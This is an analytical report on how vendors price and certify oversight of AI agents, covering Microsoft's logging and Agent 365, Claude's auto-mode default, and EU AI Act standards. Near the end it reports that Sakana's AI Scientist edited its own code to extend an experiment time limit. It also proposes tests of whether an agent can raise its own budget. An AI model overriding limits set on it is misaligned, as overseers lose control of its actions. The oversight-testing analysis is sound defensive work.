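Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July. Cybersecurity Dive describes days of harsh criticism, during which officials from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said they would press vendors to stop charging extra for security features. On 19 July, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that customers with standard auditing would get the email-access log and more than 30 other types of record at no added cost. Microsoft would also keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of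 90.

Microsoft said it made the change in response to growing attacks by governments and after working closely with customers and CISA. It added that logs don't prevent attacks, and that customers differ in where they want to store them and for how long. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said her agency had been working with the company for over a year. The break-in therefore probably hastened a change already under discussion. Still, Microsoft had not made the log free after a year of talks, and it announced the change eight days after the disclosure.

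### What "free" left out

Microsoft did not extend the wider access to all federal agencies until February 2024, The Hacker News reported, more than six months after the intrusion became public. In *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, a Microsoft blog post for those agencies, ckahsen (2024) warned that two logs the post calls critical stayed off until the customer enabled them. These logs record what people search for in email and shared files. ckahsen also warned that the new records could increase the data flowing into an agency's monitoring software as much as tenfold, so an agency that hadn't planned for this might face unexpected bills.

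Premium customers also kept some advantages. Microsoft continued to store their logs for a year by default, with an option to extend this to ten, and gave them faster and broader export.

Retention matters because investigators often don't know at first how far back to look. Microsoft was telling customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. By then, according to Wes Miller, an analyst at the independent research firm Directions on Microsoft (2023), customers with the cheaper E3 licence couldn't look back before June 2023, and those with the premium E5 licence could look back only to September 2022. Even the new 180-day default would have taken E3 customers back only to about March 2023, leaving nearly two years of the period unexamined.

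The Lisbon traveller's employer would have an easier time. If the agent books two hotels on 14 January and finance notices on 20 March, a 90-day log still contains both bookings. But if nobody notices until the annual accounts the following January, the bookings will have dropped out of even a 180-day log six months earlier.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts, wrote that charging for detailed security logs "should stop". It recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, give customers the logs without extra charge and keep them for at least six months. It accepted that many customers would still need to buy tools to analyse the logs.

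### Wyden's argument about incentives

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, told Cybersecurity Dive that as Microsoft's cybersecurity business grew past $15 billion, the company's incentive was to deliver insecure products to customers and "upsell them on cybersecurity add-ons".

Wyden (2025) returned to the argument in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft. The letter concerns a 2024 attack in which hackers stole sensitive data on 5.6 million patients from the hospital chain Ascension. They exploited RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that Windows still supported by default, although it also included a secure alternative. Wyden wrote that Microsoft chooses the defaults and most organisations never change them. He compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services". Microsoft replied that disabling RC4 outright would break many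 customers' systems.

The logging case supports part of this argument. Microsoft charged for a log that customers needed to notice a break-in, and its own errors had made the break-in possible. But this doesn't show that Microsoft withheld the log to make customers feel unsafe. It would have acted the same way if its only reasons were that detailed logs are expensive to store and that large customers will pay for them.

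Charging for logs can do harm even if nobody intends it. The State Department paid for the premium log, which ended up helping 21 other organisations, whatever licences they held. A customer deciding whether to buy a log has no reason to count benefits to others. Suppose a premium log costs €100,000 a year, saves the buyer €60,000 and saves the vendor's other customers €200,000. The buyer will turn it down, although it is worth €260,000 in total. This is a good reason to include logs in the basic product. It applies less to features such as spending forecasts, which help only the customer that buys them.

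### Paying separately to oversee agents

Microsoft now sells oversight of agents as a separate product, Agent 365, which went on general sale on 1 May 2026. It gives administrators one place to list, limit and monitor agents built by Microsoft and other companies. At the launch, Microsoft (2026) argued that "you can't govern what you can't see". In its licensing FAQ, the company distinguishes Copilot, which provides the AI's abilities, from Agent 365, which is about "controlling what AI is allowed to do".

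As of June 2026, Microsoft listed Agent 365 at $15 per user a month. It was also part of the E7 suite, which cost $99 and included the Copilot assistant. Any business with a Microsoft cloud subscription got some of the controls without paying more. These let administrators see a register of the company's agents, approve an agent for use, decide who could use it, and block or delete it. The business had to pay extra to limit the tools an agent could use, set rules to stop it leaking data, and detect and block attacks on it.

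That division is more generous than the one the State Department's rule depended on, because an employer can remove a misbehaving agent without buying anything. But limiting what an agent can do is a fairly basic control, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

The price is also higher than $15 for many customers, because Agent 365 requires an underlying licence. Large companies need E5 or an equivalent pair of security packages. Microsoft's FAQ gives the example of an organisation with 5,000 office staff on E3, 1,000 on E5, and 2,500 frontline workers who have the right security package. It can buy Agent 365 for the last two groups but not for the 5,000 on E3, even though they use Copilot.

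In December 2025 Microsoft announced that from July 2026 the list price of E3 would rise to $39 per user a month and that of E5 to $60. At those prices, adding Agent 365 for an employee on E3 costs $21 a month for the upgrade to E5 and $15 for Agent 365 itself. For 100 employees that is $43,200 a year, compared with $18,000 if they already have E5. The upgrade also includes security tools unrelated to agents, so it would be unfair to count all of the extra money as the price of oversight, but the employer still has to pay it.

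The terms are hard to follow in places. Microsoft's June FAQ lists agents' audit logs as both a free and a paid feature, without explaining the difference. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026), a reposted copy of the FAQ from 13 August, still lists them among the free features. Any written list of gaps an employer gets from Microsoft should therefore cover the free and paid versions separately. Microsoft also requires a licence for anyone who uses or manages an agent that relies on the paid features, but concedes that customers have limited ways to see who those people are.

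In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. Because the register is free, this figure doesn't show how many customers have or use the paid controls. Microsoft was also giving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others their own identities in its system, so that administrators could revoke their access. Many of these features were still in preview and varied by agent vendor.

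Government customers had to wait longer for the full suite. In May, Microsoft said E7 wasn't ready for them and set 1 October as the date for a government version (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*).

### Five plans compared

The table compares three Claude plans, as of late November 2026, with Microsoft's free and paid controls, as of June 2026. (In auto mode, a classifier does most of the approving.)

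| Plan | Records for the customer | Central rules | Required approval | What an administrator can shut off | Charge for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro and Max (individuals) | No log export or event stream | None | Only what users require of themselves | Nothing, as there is no administrator | None for the classifier |
| Claude Team | Event stream, if the customer sets it up | Starting mode for every user | A prompt for chosen tools | Auto mode, even in sessions under way | None for the classifier |
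| Claude Enterprise | Event stream, session transcripts and audit log export | As for Team | As for Team | As for Team | Classifier can count as paid usage |
| Microsoft cloud subscription | Agent audit logs, with 180 days as the standard default | Who may use each agent | An administrator approves the agent, not each action | Any registered agent | None |
| Agent 365 | Adds detailed usage data and a map of connected agents | Adds limits on tools and data | As above | Adds automatic blocking of detected threats | $15 per user a month, plus the underlying licence |

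"Required approval" covers two different controls. A Claude administrator can make the agent ask before it uses a particular tool, so a traveller would see a prompt before the agent paid for a hotel. In Microsoft's list, it means approving the agent itself, once, before anyone asks it to book anything. Blocking an agent may keep people from restarting it but not halt a payment already in progress, so a buyer still has to measure how long a real stop takes.

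Private users get the fewest controls. A traveller who uses Claude Pro to book a holiday can write rules for the agent but has no independent record of what it did. They can't get one by buying Microsoft's Agent 365 for $15, because it requires a business, education or frontline-worker licence. The Claude event stream sends its records to the customer's own systems, so a company that wants to keep them for a year has to store them itself.

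### How Claude's default changed

A customer may have a control but never use it because the product defaults to a different setting. Anthropic changed Claude's default setting in stages during 2026.

| Date | New sessions that start in auto mode | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Claude Code on individual and Team plans | Enterprise customers, and developers using Anthropic's API or a cloud provider |
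| Late October | Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Enterprise customers, until Anthropic emails their administrators |
| By 24 November | Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider | Organisations using the settings for health data, and runs that a program starts without a person present |

Anthropic announced the first change on 7 August, giving individuals a week's notice. Enterprise and developer access remained opt-in so that administrators had time to review the change, and the company said it planned to switch their default within about a month. The November default requires a recent version of Claude Code, so an Enterprise customer that delays updates may still have the old default.

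People on individual plans could go back to manual approval. If they had already chosen another default, Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch, and it kept their setting if they declined. The main difference was that administrators could decide for everyone in their organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can fix the starting mode or remove auto mode altogether. If a session is running in auto mode when the setting that removes it arrives, the session leaves that mode.

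Unless an administrator has removed auto mode, a person who chooses manual approval in Claude Code has to keep choosing it. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the prompt can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, so someone tired of prompts can get rid of them with the same click that answers one.

Many Claude Code users had already turned off prompts that annoyed them. The new default interrupts them less, so they have much less reason to change it. Most will probably keep it, much as people left pre-ticked boxes ticked on cookie banners.

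This did not necessarily harm individual users. If the classifier catches far more dangerous commands than tired people do, most individual users became safer in August, before the companies that paid for Enterprise. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team plans for the classifier on 7 August, and said it planned to do the same for Enterprise and developer customers. According to its documentation in late November, separate classifier calls still counted toward those customers' usage, but there are no separate calls when Anthropic's server performs the check as part of the ordinary request.

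The change left careful reviewers who missed the notice worse off. An administrator could protect such reviewers by, for example, requiring manual approval for the team that handles payments while letting everyone else use auto mode. Reviewers on individual plans had to notice the change and undo it themselves.

### When oversight is a product

Selling oversight separately gives a vendor a good reason to make it work. A company that pays $180,000 a year to cover 1,000 employees is likely to ask what it is getting, and its security staff may test the controls before renewing. This raises v in the earlier inequality, because more of the profit comes from buyers who can tell real controls from cosmetic ones. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to expose faults in competitors' agents, but less reason to publicize faults in its own.

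The same revenue discourages the vendor from improving the basic product. If Microsoft let every customer limit agents' tools, some would stop paying $15 for Agent 365. That lost income adds to the cost of building real control into the basic product, even if the engineering is already done. Wyden's argument is strongest here because it requires Microsoft only to keep a useful control in Agent 365, not to make anything worse.

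Both effects can operate at once. In 2023, Microsoft's premium log was good enough to expose a sophisticated intrusion, but its standard customers couldn't see the evidence. Pressure can also move features into the standard product. Microsoft did this with MailItemsAccessed, and its free controls for agents now include audit logs from the start. Tool limits might also become standard, but it would be unwise to rely on that, since Microsoft moved MailItemsAccessed only after a break-in that reached the commerce secretary's mailbox.

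A sensible rule would require the basic product to include whatever people need to notice, stop or undo a harmful action, and let vendors charge for analysis and convenience. This is close to the Board's position on logs. Some cases would still be hard, such as threat detection, which people need to notice attacks but which is expensive to run and must be updated as new attacks appear.

An employer choosing an agent risks testing one product and buying another, because a sales demonstration or free trial may include the most expensive plan, with an engineer from the vendor adjusting the settings. The employer should run its planted errors, timed stops and log checks on the plan it intends to buy, in a new account with the vendor's default settings. It can then repeat the tests with the settings it would use in practice. If the agent catches the duplicate hotel only on the top plan, the employer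 knows what the higher price buys. If the agent catches it on the cheaper plan once somebody changes a setting, the employer can buy that plan, provided somebody is responsible for checking that the setting stays changed.

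## How much a seal or certificate proves

A five-person firm that wants an agent to book its travel is unlikely to test the product by planting wrong dates in its own bookings or comparing 300 actions with a log. It will probably look for a badge on the vendor's website showing that someone else has checked it. The vendor usually chooses and pays the certifier, so the certifier has a reason to keep the vendor happy. Websites and makers of medical software used outside certification long before anyone sold agents, with mixed results.

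### A privacy code that nobody checked

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). It let a website describe its privacy practices in code that a browser could read. A short version, the compact policy, used three- and four-letter tokens to describe what the site did with cookies. By default, Internet Explorer blocked third-party cookies that had no compact policy, or whose policy showed that the site collected identifying data without offering a choice.

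A site that wanted its cookies accepted therefore had to send a policy, but nobody checked whether the policy was true. For *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them. They counted only errors that software could detect from the code itself, such as contradictions and missing or invalid tokens. Some looked like typing mistakes, but others are harder to excuse. Amazon's entire policy was "AMZN", and Facebook's in 2009 was "HONK".

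Internet Explorer would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies. It checked for combinations of tokens that it classed as bad and ignored anything it didn't recognise, so it could block cookies from a site that honestly declared an unwelcome practice while accepting them from a site that sent gibberish.

Webmasters also copied policies from one another. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid policy as a workaround for a browser problem, and it appeared 2,756 times. A blog post offered another that would get cookies past any privacy setting, which appeared 4,360 times. This second policy contained no detectable errors, so a stricter browser would have accepted it too. Leon and colleagues checked 30 sites that used it by hand. They found no written privacy policy at 15, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the code.

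Lorrie Cranor, who co-wrote the study, had already called one such trick a clear violation of the specification in a January 2002 email, because it added a token that basically meant "just kidding". Regulators from several countries agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding, but eight years later the FTC had still not acted against a company over a false one.

The question "Does your agent support human approval?" on a buyer's questionnaire has the same weakness. A vendor may lose the sale by answering "partly" but will probably never have to prove a "yes".

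### The seal that attracted the wrong sites

A certifier is supposed to provide the missing check. TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals, had certified 391 sites that sent compact policies, including Facebook, and 134 of those policies contained errors.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, by Benjamin Edelman (2009), tested more generally whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site. (He is not Lauren Edelman, the sociologist who studied symbolic compliance.) He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the member lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnLine.

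| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without one | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw TRUSTe's seal should have trusted the site less. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A site with something to hide gains more from looking safe than a famous shop does, so such sites will most want a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from a site it refused. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

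Early members had helped make the seal worth buying. None of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. This trend is approximate because Edelman judged the early members by their later behaviour.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also fairly objected to the standard used to judge sites, since its own rules didn't limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle adware. Edelman raised this point himself. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a 12% failure rate doesn't show that TRUSTe rejected the right applicants, and visitors who saw the seal on a checkout page probably took it as a general sign of safety.

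In 2014 the FTC alleged that the web privacy firm TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised between 2006 and January 2013, and had let sites go on calling it a non-profit after it became a business in 2008. Neither allegation depended on a definition of "trustworthy". *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the agency as saying that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers." TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

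### A test with 16 known answers

The certifier of eClinicalWorks, the health records vendor whose audit log came up earlier, had the kind of proper test that might have helped TRUSTe do better. To be certified, the software had to retrieve drugs by their standard codes. The government alleged that the company knew which 16 codes the test would use and typed only those into the program, instead of giving it access to a complete database.

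A random test would have been much harder to pass this way. If the tester had drawn codes from a hypothetical list of 10,000, software that could handle only 16 of them would have had a 0.16% chance of getting the first one right.

The government alleged that the audit log was inaccurate and that the software's drug interaction checks were unreliable in some situations. If so, doctors could buy certified software with a certified log and be unable to rely on either. The certifier didn't uncover the problem. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, brought the lawsuit and received about $30 million, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* (2017). The company denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

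The settlement required eClinicalWorks to hire an outside organisation to assess its quality controls and report every six months for five years. Federal rules now also require vendors to test how certified software exchanges data in real use. This makes it harder to pass by preparing for 16 known questions, but the vendor runs the test and writes the report itself, as in eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing* (2026).

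An agent vendor could end up in the same position without cheating. If a certifier always tests with the same ten faulty bookings, engineers will adjust the confirmation screen until people catch those ten, which might make other faulty bookings harder to spot.

### Certificates that did tell buyers something

BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better than TRUSTe's in Edelman's study. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine examined them in detail. The evidence that this worked is weak. If BBBOnLine's 287 members had been untrustworthy at the same rate as uncertified sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. The checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

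Crash tests are a much stronger example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, usually buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results, including the bad ones. It has found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Its funders pay claims when people get hurt, and carmakers can't choose a more lenient tester.

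Even these tests had the same problem as the 16 codes. In 2012 the institute began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side, and carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. The institute then started rating the passenger side as well.

The closest precedent for agents is a planted-fault test for hospital prescribing software. The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit founded by large employers, gives hospitals invented patients and dangerous prescriptions to enter, such as a drug to which the patient is allergic. The hospital records whether its software gives a warning. David Classen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the average score rose from 54% in 2009 to 66% in 2018. By 2018 almost every American hospital had certified software,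 but the software still missed about a third of the dangerous prescriptions in the test.

Leapfrog tests the software as each hospital has set it up, which matters because scores varied a lot between hospitals using the same vendor's product. But the test only checks whether the software gives a warning, so a doctor who clicks past every alert would not lower the hospital's score.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

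Business buyers will see SOC 2 reports more often than any other certificate. For these reports, an auditor examines a company's general controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, following rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and in a Type 2 report, whether they also worked over a period, often six months or a year.

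For the Lisbon agent, a SOC 2 Type 2 report could be good evidence that employees who leave the vendor lose access to travellers' passport numbers, and a careful buyer would want that evidence. But SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to plant a wrong date and count how many travellers notice it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI. The auditor looks at policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records. *Human oversight & human-in-the-loop evidence*, by the compliance software company Sprinto, advises vendors to show who can intervene and how, with records of training, approvals and actual interventions.

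Approval records are easy to produce. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, and each approval would have left a record that a human had been in the loop. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for companies to evaluate their AI systems, but it doesn't set a planted-fault test or a minimum catch rate, so the certificate alone doesn't show that a vendor has measured its catch rate. A conscientious vendor could do so under its own ISO/IEC 42001 programme, and a buyer should ask for the figure if it has.

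### AIUC-1 and the insurance attached to it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a certificate for agents themselves. It has more than 50 controls. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026) explains that outside auditors check the evidence for these controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate. The tests include attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the tests run at least every three months.

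This is more useful than SOC 2 to a buyer of agents, because testers try to make the product misbehave. But they test how the agent responds to faults, not how the person supervising it does. If they try to trigger an unauthorised refund and the agent's payment limit blocks it, the agent passes, and the testers don't learn whether a tired employee would have approved the refund.

Human review plays a small part in the standard. AIUC describes human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control. A separate control for flagging risky outputs to a human reviewer was optional in the version that myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs* reproduced in April 2026. Its core evidence was a document defining "high-risk" and a screenshot of the detection rules or code. A description of who reviews the flagged items was supplemental, and the control didn't require evidence of how many bad outputs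 the reviewers stopped.

AIUC seems to want more than this in principle. It told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that staff should be able to pause an agent and that someone should test whether the intervention works.

The certificate's independence is harder to assess. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites Zack Korman, who found the gap in Copilot's log, as seeing a conflict of interest at every step.

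According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also works with vendors to close any gaps before it runs the technical tests. Accredited certifiers of management systems, by contrast, are not allowed to consult for the companies they certify. The consortium behind AIUC-1 includes agent vendors such as Salesforce and HubSpot and likely buyers such as JP Morgan, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author is also a member. Still, a standard written without anyone who builds agents would probably be worse.

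AIUC's founders reply that insurance keeps them honest because AIUC would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, do the crash testing. This argument is serious because crash tests have worked well, but insurers pay for those tests and carmakers can't opt out, whereas agent vendors choose to apply for AIUC-1.

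The incentive is also limited to losses the policy covers. Suppose an agent books the wrong week, the traveller clicks "Confirm", and the policy excludes losses from actions the customer approved. AIUC then loses nothing when the prompt fails to catch the mistake. An insurer can also protect itself by raising the premium or lowering the coverage limit, even if nobody improves the product.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. A buyer would also need to know how many succeeded. Fifty successes in 5,000 attacks would be a 1% failure rate, but that rate wouldn't show a bank whether all fifty involved payments.

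| Proof | What somebody checks | Planted faults | People's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general controls | Not required | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the vendor manages AI | Not required | Not required |
| AIUC-1 | Controls, and the agent's behaviour under attack | Yes, against the agent | Not part of the human-review control |
| AIUC-1 insurance | The certification results, to price the risk | Through AIUC-1 | No separate test of reviewers |

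### What vendors publish without a certificate

Buyers could do without certificates if vendors published their own test results, but few do. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents in their index disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party tests. Compliance certificates were much more common, and only five agents had no compliance standard on record.

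A security credential doesn't show that users can stop an agent. HubSpot listed SOC 2 among its credentials for the Breeze agents and said that a security firm had tried to break into the product, but it didn't publish the method or the results. Breeze was also one of four agents that ran on their own with no documented way for a user to stop them.

HubSpot may have had a stop control that it didn't document. Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments when asked for corrections. The findings also stop at the end of 2025. However, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same shortage of safety information in an earlier and differently chosen set of agents, so vendors had at least some warning that people were looking.

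### Working out what a certificate is worth

A certificate covers a particular product at a particular time. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. For example, an audit of Claude Code in July 2026 would have examined the default that auto mode replaced for individual users in August.

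If the certificate does cover the right product, its value depends on who else could have got it. Edelman puts the condition as

P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad)

In words, good products must be more likely to get the seal than bad ones. Suppose 30% of travel-booking agents have prompts that really help people catch errors. The chance that a certified agent is one of them would then be:

| Who gets the certificate | Chance that a certified agent has good prompts |
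|---|---|
| 90% of good agents and 10% of bad ones | 79% |
| 90% of good agents and 60% of bad ones | 39% |
| 90% of both | 30% |
| Bad agents 2.2 times as often as good ones, as with TRUSTe | 16% |

This calculation doesn't use the number of controls in the standard. A buyer won't know the real percentages, but can ask the certifier how many applicants it has refused and why. A certifier that has never refused anyone may still have done some good by making vendors fix their products before certifying them. If so, it should be able to show what the vendors fixed and how many more errors people caught afterwards.

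## What a standard would have to measure

A certificate is only as informative as the standard behind it, and a vendor can meet many oversight standards just by adding a feature. A standard can also test how well a feature works, as the rules for car brakes do. A rule that every car must have brakes is a presence requirement, which an inspector can check by looking. European and American rules also set a performance requirement. A new car braking from 100 km/h must stop within about 70 metres, and someone has to drive the car to check this.

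Any prompt satisfies a rule that an agent must show approval prompts. A rule that people must refuse at least half of the dangerous actions they see would require a test. Most current rules and drafts for agents require a safeguard to exist but don't test whether it works.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. They normally wouldn't cover an agent that books travel, or most coding agents. They would probably apply if the Lisbon traveller's employer used the same agent to shortlist job candidates.

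Article 12 requires these systems to allow "the automatic recording of events". Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs they control for "at least six months", and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers' own logs. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Apart from setting a retention period, these articles only require that logs and qualified overseers be present. An inspector could check compliance by looking at a storage setting, a training record and a staff list.

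Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The word "effectively" suggests a result, but the Act doesn't provide a way to measure it. A vendor could therefore read it as requiring only a screen, a button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, while a regulator could read it as requiring that overseers catch a high share of the system's errors.

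These articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. That gives vendors a reason to launch early, and it is unclear how many ordinary model updates would count as significant changes.

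### The drafts that will define "effectively"

Technical standards will probably settle much of what Article 14 means in practice. Regulators presume that a vendor complies with the matching part of the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules.

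According to the German engineering association VDE, a single standard, prEN 18229-1, was originally meant to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since split it, and the May draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, and the version from Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until 7 October.

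The headings in Part 3 are more promising than the Act. One clause covers "Reaction timeframe", which could make a vendor compare how fast its agent can do damage with how fast a person can respond. Another covers cases where nobody could intervene in time, as at PocketOS. Separate requirements cover overriding an output, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. The draft also has a clause called "Testing for automation bias".

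That clause could become either kind of requirement. It might oblige vendors to plant errors, count how many reviewers miss them and publish the figure. Or it might let a vendor comply by trying the product on five colleagues and filing a note. To tell which, a standard-setter should check whether the final wording specifies who takes part in the test, what they must catch and who sees the result.

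There may be little time to change it. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards bodies announced that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment round went well. Any comments would then wait for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary, and it is understandable given the missed deadlines. But if the shortcut applies to Part 3, a standard without a catch rate could be in force for years before anybody adds one.

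Companies that will have to meet a standard can also send experts to help write it. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Standards outside the AI Act

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging, and the European draft builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical detail, while the European one ties it to the Act. Another international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, covers human oversight, but it offers only guidance and sets no requirements that a vendor could fail to meet.

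The US standards agency, NIST, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work concentrated on security, how agents identify themselves and how they work together. The work on identity could help with logs, since an employer can't tell who booked a hotel if the agent has no identity of its own. But none of this work measures whether people catch agents' mistakes.

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, tells organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" and to choose the points at which a person must approve an action. It also advises them to check that this oversight keeps working, which comes closer to a performance requirement than most texts do. But the framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

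| Text | Operative words or main subject | Kind of requirement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | "the automatic recording of events", with logs kept "at least six months" | Presence | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Performance in aim, but with no measure | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | "the necessary competence, training and authority" | Presence | Same dates |
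| prEN 18229-1 | "requirements, and guidance for logging of AI systems" | Mostly presence, judging by its headings | Draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | "Testing for automation bias" | Could be either | Draft, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | "requirements for logging of events in AI systems", in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* | Presence | Final draft, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems" | Guidance only | Draft, November 2025 |
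| NIST's initiative | Security, identity and interoperability | No measure of oversight | Launched February 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | "meaningfully accountable" | Presence, with advice to check effectiveness | Voluntary, January 2026 |

### Turning the tests into a standard

A vendor could publish the results of all the tests for dashboards, settings, stop buttons, approval prompts, logs and pricing plans. Together, these tests would make a reasonable performance standard.

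| Part | Measure | Method | Result to publish | What a cosmetic product would score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Errors people catch with and without it | Plant errors in half of a set of finished runs, and assign displays at random | Both catch rates, correct runs rejected, and confidence in missed errors | Same catch rate, higher confidence |
| Settings | Whether the agent can still do what the user has forbidden | Switch off calendar access, then add an invented appointment | Every route tested, and any still open | The switch stays off, but the agent finds the appointment |
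| Stop and undo | Harmful actions that take effect and remain | Stop a run on dummy data from a desk and from a phone, then press undo | Time to notice, time to halt, and actions completed and restored | The screen shows "stopped" while queued actions continue |
| Approval | Dangerous and safe actions refused | Alter one prompt per person at a random point | Both refusal rates, early and late in a session | People refuse dangerous and safe actions equally often |
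| Log | Completed actions with no usable entry | Compare scripted actions with an outside record | Missing entries for each kind of action | Every entry is intact, but some actions have none |
| Terms of access | Whether results hold on the plan people buy | Repeat the tests on each plan with its default settings | A separate set of results for each plan | Good results only on the most expensive plan |

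The approval test has to report two refusal rates because a vendor could raise the catch rate by making every prompt look alarming.

The settings test should cover limits as well as access. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Sakana AI gave its research agent, the AI Scientist, a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A tester could check for this in a travel-booking agent by setting a budget of €400, offering only flights that cost more, and seeing whether the agent can raise the budget itself.

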